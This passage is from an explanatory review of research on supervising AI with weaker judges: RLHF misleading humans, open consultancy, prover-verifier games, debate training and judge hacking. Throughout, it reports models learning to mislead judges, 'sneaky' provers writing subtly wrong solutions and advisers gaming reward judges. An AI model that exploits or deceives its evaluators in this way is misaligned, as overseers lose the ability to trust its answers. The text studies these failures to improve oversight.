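Later work weakened the result for passages. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. During training, the model received only the first few hundred words of passages several thousand words long, and the reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models had little basis for scoring a right answer above a wrong one. In the formula, this means *H* − *F* was close to zero.

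When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the reward based on general preferences, accuracy rose along with the reward. They also switched to a newer model and did not repeat the test with human judges, so this was not a full replication. Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten texts in training and that real judges don't have time to check long documents either. Both groups accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how much this experiment shows about ordinary training.

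This criticism applies less to the programming result. Shortening cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and the critics did not rerun that experiment with the flaw fixed. But the experiment had only ten judges, and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049).

### Letting the adviser choose its side

Training an adviser to be convincing might still lead it to the truth. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this can happen even if the adviser knows more than the judge and wants to deceive her.

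In his proposal, the adviser picks an answer and defends it, and the judge says how likely she thinks it is to be right. Her stated probability is the adviser's reward. After training, the developer simply uses whichever answer the adviser picks. Let *c*<sub>right</sub> be the probability the judge would give the right answer after hearing the best case for it, and *c*<sub>wrong</sub> the probability she would give the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that. An adviser that has learned to maximise its reward picks the right answer whenever

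*c*<sub>right</sub> > *c*<sub>wrong</sub>,

whatever it would prefer her to believe. Its choices are then right as often as the truth has the stronger case.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Questions | Judge's confidence after the best case for the right answer | Judge's confidence after the best case for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 70% | 60% |
| 20 of 100 | 60% | 70% |

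If an experimenter assigned the adviser's side by coin toss, this judge would do no better than chance. She ends up more than 50 percent confident in every answer she hears defended, so she accepts them all, and half are wrong. An adviser trained to choose its side would pick the right answer on 80 questions, because training uses a weak signal in the judge's confidence that is lost when her confidence is reduced to a yes-or-no decision.

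An adviser that always argued for the wrong answer would earn an average of 62 per question instead of 70, so training would push it towards choosing the stronger case. Training also averages out random variation in the judge's ratings. If her confidence often swings by 20 points at random, a single comparison can easily favour the wrong side, but over thousands of questions the adviser can learn which arguments tend to persuade her. Averaging doesn't remove her systematic mistakes, such as trusting any program that passes two simple tests.

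Letting the adviser choose which side to defend has a further advantage when finding the answer takes a long calculation. An adviser with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation, since the result may go against it. An adviser that can choose benefits from doing the calculation first and then defending the result.

Akbir Khan, who had led an experiment in which debate helped human judges, objected that the truth may not have the stronger case when only one adviser speaks. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the non-expert could accept only one, so how convincing an argument is depends on whether an opponent gets to answer it.

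If both arguments in the illustration left the judge 70 percent confident, a deceptive adviser could choose the wrong answer on all 100 questions and be just as convincing. Assigning its side at random would at least make half of its answers right. Roger accepts this but points out that someone who knew the two cases were equally convincing should not consult the adviser at all. He also agrees that debate will probably work better with very capable advisers, because the exchange between arguments often matters, but he thinks only experiments can show when.

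Another participant replied that debate could also let the adviser choose its answer, so comparing open consultancy with debate over assigned answers is not quite fair. Roger agreed that debate could gain the same benefits in training.

Roger notes that ordinary RLHF is close to open consultancy, since the model chooses what to say and gets a higher reward if it convinces the reward model. The experiment with passages was set up in much the same way. Its first version seems to have failed partly because neither the adviser nor the reward model had the information that would have made the case for the truth stronger.

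### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can reward correctness directly. This removes the incentive to win approval for wrong answers, but the explanation itself earns no reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

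The researchers asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Before the model had this training, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

To keep solutions readable, the researchers used a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier on solutions they know to be right or wrong. They then train the prover to play two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both roles, the prover gets the most reward for solutions the verifier scores highly, but these must be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The next round starts with a new verifier, whose training includes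 the latest sneaky solutions.

The aim is similar to that of the interactive proofs with the coloured balls. The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject wrong ones from a sneaky prover of similar ability. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

Human contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although nobody had trained the prover on human verdicts. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) summarises this as training that made text easier for people to evaluate, but by the end people judged the solutions only about as well as those the model wrote before this training. The game therefore preserved readability while the model's accuracy rose.

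By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax. To reduce it, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check.

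The mistakes in sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds, and people judged these solutions less accurately, though the human test came from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. A developer who runs this game also ends up with a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

The difference in size between the models mattered too. The game worked when the verifier was trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computing power. With a verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and people again found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen settings could explain these failures, but they suspect a verifier can be too weak to check the work.

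Training the verifier and rewarding the prover both required known answers, but judges need the most help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Training against an opponent

A developer without an answer key can add an opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI judges only in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison group.

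In the single-model version, the adviser wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The adviser's reward was the share of votes in favour of the solution. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted, and earned a reward for every vote against it. The same model played adviser and critic, and learned from both roles.

| Source of the adviser's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
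|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. With the judge alone, the adviser's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall, because it learned to influence the verdict in ways unrelated to the mathematics. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy and the judge's performance held up for much longer. This matters more than closing the gap, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. A method that stays near its peak is therefore safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

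The experiment also bears on Roger's claim that training can override an adviser's goals. The researchers told some advisers to give wrong answers. These advisers started out much less accurate, but training brought them to about the same peak accuracy as the others, with or without a critic. At least for a while, solving the problem was the easier way to win votes. However, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, an instruction is a weak substitute for a goal acquired in training. Accuracy also declined later in training without a critic, which shows that the truth can have the stronger case on a smaller share of questions as the adviser learns more about the judge.

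The critic needed restraining too. In early trials it wrote at great length and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critics to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle mistake can take more than that to explain. The researchers think that without such limits, debate training will probably end with one side exploiting the judge.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Early in training, it often conceded even when it could have objected, but it rarely conceded later because doing so earned no reward. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It made slow progress, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it to do only that.

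When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the adviser learned to exploit it sooner. Letting the adviser reply to the critic partly made up for this.

### Who should get the reward?

An opponent might also help at an earlier stage, when a judge labels answers as right or wrong to provide rewards for later training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, again only with AI judges. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

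One model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer, so neither model had to defend something it thought was false. The comparison was open consultancy, but it did not include the training to be convincing that Roger proposes. The judge's score ran from 0 to 100 and gave equal weight to its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
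|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The first change falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, because the judge then does better without a critic.

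In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the adviser to give more like it. In the formula, *F* falls while *H* stays about the same, so the adviser gains more from being right.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the judge also checked the critic's claims. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts, these judges had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91 percent of cases with a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. Because there were only five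 pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

A single objection was enough in the pairings where debate helped, and further rounds of argument left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. Kenton's result with the weakened judge is consistent with this, because the reply in that study helped over the course of training, whereas Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels. Better labels should lead to better advisers, but an adviser trained on them might also find the remaining mistakes.

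### How quickly, and how far, judges are fooled

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge is most at risk when it is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether how quickly and how far training exploits a judge depends on this gap in capability or on the judge's own quality. The experiments, which involved no human participants, paired two small advisers with several AI judges in 12 combinations on school mathematics problems. Most of the judges were at least as large as the advisers.

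As training went on, judges approved more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded approval. Yet the advisers' average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell under the weaker judges. When Wang rewarded the larger adviser for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller adviser showed no clear gain even then, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

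Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, which a developer might have taken as a sign that the training was working. In the four combinations that Wang checked more closely, most of the rise came from the adviser giving its usual answer more consistently, and that answer did not clearly improve.

Some of the accepted mistakes were very simple. For example, the strongest judge approved a solution that correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

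The table shows the results when three judges from the same family supervised the smaller adviser. The middle column gives the chance, before training, that the judge would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | Ranked right above wrong | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% |
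| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 16% | 47% |

Better judges were fooled less by the end, both here and across all 12 combinations (a correlation of −0.69, with an uncertainty range of −0.94 to −0.14). Across model families, a judge's size did not reliably predict how much it was fooled. Judges with seven or eight billion parameters came to approve 37 to 85 percent of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first, depending on which developer had made the judge.

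Why some judges give way sooner than others is less clear. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, a judge with a larger lead over its adviser gave way after about 26 training steps, while a stronger judge with a smaller lead lasted about 90. This suggests that the judge's quality matters more than its lead, but the data from all 12 combinations could not separate the two explanations. They also provide little evidence about the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, in which the adviser is well ahead of the judge.

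The judges in Wang's and Kenton's training experiments never changed, so a trick that worked once kept working. Kirchner's verifiers stayed reliable for longer, partly because each new one was trained on the previous round's tricks, with labels showing which solutions were wrong.
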